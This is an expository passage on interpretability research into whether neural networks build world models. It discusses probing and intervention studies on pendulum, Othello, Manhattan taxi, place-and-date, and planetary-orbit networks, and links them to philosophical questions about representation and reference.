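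A good score shows only that the information is there. A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use that information. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and a probe for a pendulum's energy adds 0.6 times the first to 0.8 times the second. For the activations (1, 2), it gives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. For a second pendulum, which is swinging harder, it gives 3.2. To raise the first pendulum's reading to 3.2, we add 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) to its activations. They become (1.6, 2.8), and the probe now gives 0.96 + 2.24 = 3.2. We then let the network finish its calculation. If it uses energy, it should now make a prediction that fits a pendulum swinging harder.

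In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) made this kind of swap in a network that predicts how a pendulum will be moving a moment later. The probe recovered the energy perfectly (R² = 1.00), but swapping energies made no difference to the predictions, and the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. Two controls, a random change to the activations and a probe fitted to shuffled energy values, also had no effect. Predicting the motion doesn't require the energy, because a pendulum's next position follows from its current position and speed. The probe can find the energy because it follows from them too. When Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which does depend on energy, the same correlation was 0.97.

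They point out that their method can miss some cases where a network uses information, because the network may store it in several places and the swap changes only one of them. But the result shows why we need interventions. Shea counts a structure as a representation only if the system exploits it, and a probe alone can't show that it does.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on records of 20 million games of random legal moves. The records listed only the squares the players chose, so the network was not given the board, the discs or the rules.

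The network's first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could not have memorised the games. When the researchers removed every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible opening moves and trained the network again, its first choice was illegal 0.02% of the time on a full set of test games.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. A probe that could only add up weighted activations misread at least a fifth of the squares, but a more flexible one misread as few as 1.7%. The flexible probe misread about 26% on an untrained network, so it wasn't working out the board by itself. Next, they altered the activations until the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained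 an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, against 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, against 2.59.

This last result is the most impressive, because the network can't have learned from its training data which moves go with a position that never occurs. It supports Craik's view that a system can predict by containing something with the same relation-structure as what it predicts. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that such a network learns only which moves tend to follow which.

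The simple probe failed partly because the researchers had trained it to classify each square as black, white or empty. In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simple probes work well if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. The researchers could also change the network's moves by adding a few vectors to its activations. So when a probe fails, the network may still contain the information in a form that the probe wasn't trained to detect.

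Later work has strengthened the evidence for the board result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games with different rules, such as a variant in which trapped discs disappear. A probe fitted to one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe, so the network represented the board in the same way for both games.

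In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for representations of the game's rules as well as its board. Their probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and also three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing, and playing out of turn. They also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe on labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this method ranked the illegal move as more suspicious 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers have not yet tested by intervention whether the network uses this information to choose its moves.

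### A map of Manhattan

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The best network chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers drew the street map implied by its choices, they got a tangle that included streets that don't exist. The network also did much worse when they forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that the network was far from recovering the real street map.

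Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections, a probe detected the taxi's presence there at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but in different directions. If the taxi was south of the destination and they changed the network's internal representation to place it west, a network that relied on that representation should go east, not north. The network made the move that suited the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used a randomly chosen intersection.

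They instead trace the bad routes to interference between the signals for different intersections, because the network packs more than 4,500 intersections into a few hundred dimensions. When the taxi has travelled a long way and is still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakens, and the network sometimes picks a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the taxi's own. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, but raised the success rate on forced detours only from 63% to 72%.

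So the network is like the visitor who uses an accurate map of Chicago in Boston. The 2024 study looked only at the routes, which aren't enough to distinguish that mistake from having a bad map.

The result depends on the training data. Networks trained on the shortest routes instead of random ones contained no such map, and a probe could reliably locate only 13% to 17% of the intersections. Even in the best network, only some of the structure has a known use. Beckmann and colleagues have shown that the network uses its position to find legal turns, and a separate signal for the direction of the destination to choose between them. A probe could also read each intersection's latitude and longitude almost perfectly, but they have not shown that the network uses these coordinates.

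### Places and dates

Board games and taxi rides are small worlds with exact rules. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for information about real places and dates in ordinary language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and fitted simple probes to predict latitude and longitude, which reached an R² of 0.91 in the largest model. Probes for the year historical figures died reached 0.84.

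Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could predict locations well even if the model had no map. If a model records only which country each place is in, the probe can learn where the countries are and put every place in the middle of its country. To test for this, they fitted the probe with one country left out at a time, then tried it on places in that country. Errors roughly doubled but stayed well below chance level. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence for a map, and noted that being able to decode locations from a model does not show that the model uses them.

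Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran a control that the earlier study had not. He replaced the language model with static word vectors, which record which words each word tends to appear near and don't change with the sentence. On the same names, these reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. The language models did better mostly because they put places in the right country and people in the right century. Within those groups, neither method ordered things well. Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that one name could not stand for several people, and these predicted years of death as well as one of the smaller Llama-2 models did.

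Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how such patterns arise from word counts. Language models place the months in a circle. Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are, so that March and April go together as often as October and November. The theory then predicts that the two largest components of the vector for month number m will be proportional to

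cos(30° × m) and sin(30° × m).

Placing each month at an angle, with January at 30°, April at 120° and July at 210°, produces twelve points on a circle. Word vectors and language models closely fit this predicted circle. The circle remained even after the deletion of every sentence that mentioned two months, because the season affects many other words. For example, "January" and "February" both appear near "snow", even if they never share a sentence.

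These two papers weaken the argument from probes to maps. They also support Weatherby's argument about Saussure, but "snow" appears near "January", as "mutton" does near "roast", because of what happens in the world. A static word vector can therefore carry information about the seasons. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that training selected the vector for carrying that information, which a probe can't show.

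Researchers have since moved on to interventions. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) changed a model's activations for 1,400 song, film and book titles to suit a different year, then measured how likely the model was to give a release date within two years of the new one. The edits could change the model's answer, but how well they worked depended heavily on the layer and the year. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues, 2025) changed where a model placed objects relative to each other, such as above or to the left, and got the intended answer 74% of the time. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found weaker evidence. Its probes for spatial reasoning reached an R² of only about 0.4, and although swapping activations changed the model's answers, the spatial information was fragmentary and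 did not last across layers or tasks. Language models seem to use some information about where and when things are, but nobody has found a map in them as complete as the taxi network's.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between a planet and its sun is

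F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned this, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples of the force. They reasoned that a network that already represented forces would quickly learn to report them correctly.

Vafa and colleagues found that the network hadn't learned Newton's law of gravitation. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to another learner, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb.

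Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, reply that the extra training destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the network unchanged and fitted a simple probe to it. In unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a probe that used only the network's inputs. After the extra training, the correlation fell to 0.05. Every star in the extra examples had the same mass, which they argue encouraged the network to discard information it would need elsewhere.

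Their control shows that the network does part of the computation, but their evidence is still only a probe, and a probe could also read a quantity in the pendulum network that did not affect its predictions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, explain why a network might not need forces. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why. A network that can use many past positions can likewise fit an ellipse and continue it. When Liu and colleagues let a network use the last 100 positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the network could use only the last two, the probe recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The network that could use 100 positions also made better predictions.

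Accurate prediction doesn't show which model a network contains, or whether it contains one that physicists would recognise. This weakens the argument from predictive success to understanding. It matters less for reference, because Kepler's words referred to the planets even though he had no law of gravitation.

Interventions can also work on networks that simulate physics. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) found directions in the activations of Walrus, a large network that simulates fluids and other physical systems. By shifting the activations along these directions, they could add or remove vortices or speed up a simulation. The network's output therefore depends on something that corresponds to vortices, though this doesn't show whether the network contains the laws that govern them.

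### Human concepts and model concepts

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to compare it with people. Psychologists have asked many people to rate words, for instance by how pleasant they are or how much we know the thing by smelling or handling it. Researchers then ask a language model for the same ratings. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models trained only on text gave ratings close to people's for emotion and for how easily we can picture a thing, but did much worse on the senses and movement. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a 2025 comparison also found strong agreement on non-sensory ratings and weaker agreement on sensory and motor ones.

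*The Grounding Gap* is about abstract concepts, which some psychologists think people understand partly through bodily sensations, emotions and social experience. The researchers gave 21 models two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, and the models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. But the researchers also found features inside two of the models that corresponded to sensation, inner states and social life, so the difference may lie partly in how models use what they have learned.

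These comparisons support Harnad's view that perception contributes something that a dictionary can't. They also support Piantadosi and Hill on the non-sensory aspects of meaning, where relations among words seem to be enough to reproduce much of what people report. They don't show that a model's word "rose" fails to refer to roses, since Putnam can refer to elms without being able to recognise one.

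### What is the Othello network's board a board of?

The interventions show that the Othello network uses an internal structure that matches the board. But the researchers chose the probe's labels, such as "E6 is black", just as the programmer chose to pair HOT with temperatures above thirty degrees. How the network uses the structure could help explain why one label is better than another, but it may not narrow the choice to one.

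One rival interpretation is that the structure represents only which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues took several networks that had learned Othello and trained them further to report the whole board. The reported boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks had learned Othello by being trained to predict moves, so mistakes about the board mattered only when they changed which moves were legal. This is the frog problem again, with "board" and "legal moves" in place of "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing". Experiments can make some progress on this problem. The taxi network has similar activations at intersections with the same legal turns, but a probe can still tell nearly all of these intersections apart, and the network's choices depend on which one the taxi is at. The network therefore represents more than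 a list of legal turns.

No experiment of this kind would help with Newman's rivals. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. The probes for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation of one set raised it to 0.98, against 0.68 for random probes. The network had learned the same structure for both versions. A puzzle with 64 lamps that turn red or blue by the same rules as Othello discs could produce records identical to the Othello records, and a network trained on them could be identical too. Every probe and intervention would then give the same results, so we could label the probe's output "lamps" as easily as "discs".

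The source of the training records presumably settles whether a network contains a model of the world, if anything does. Li and colleagues trained one network on games from Othello championships and another on computer-generated games. The second network contains the more accurate board, with 1.7% of squares misread at best, against 9.4% for the first, but only the first learned from records of games that people had played.
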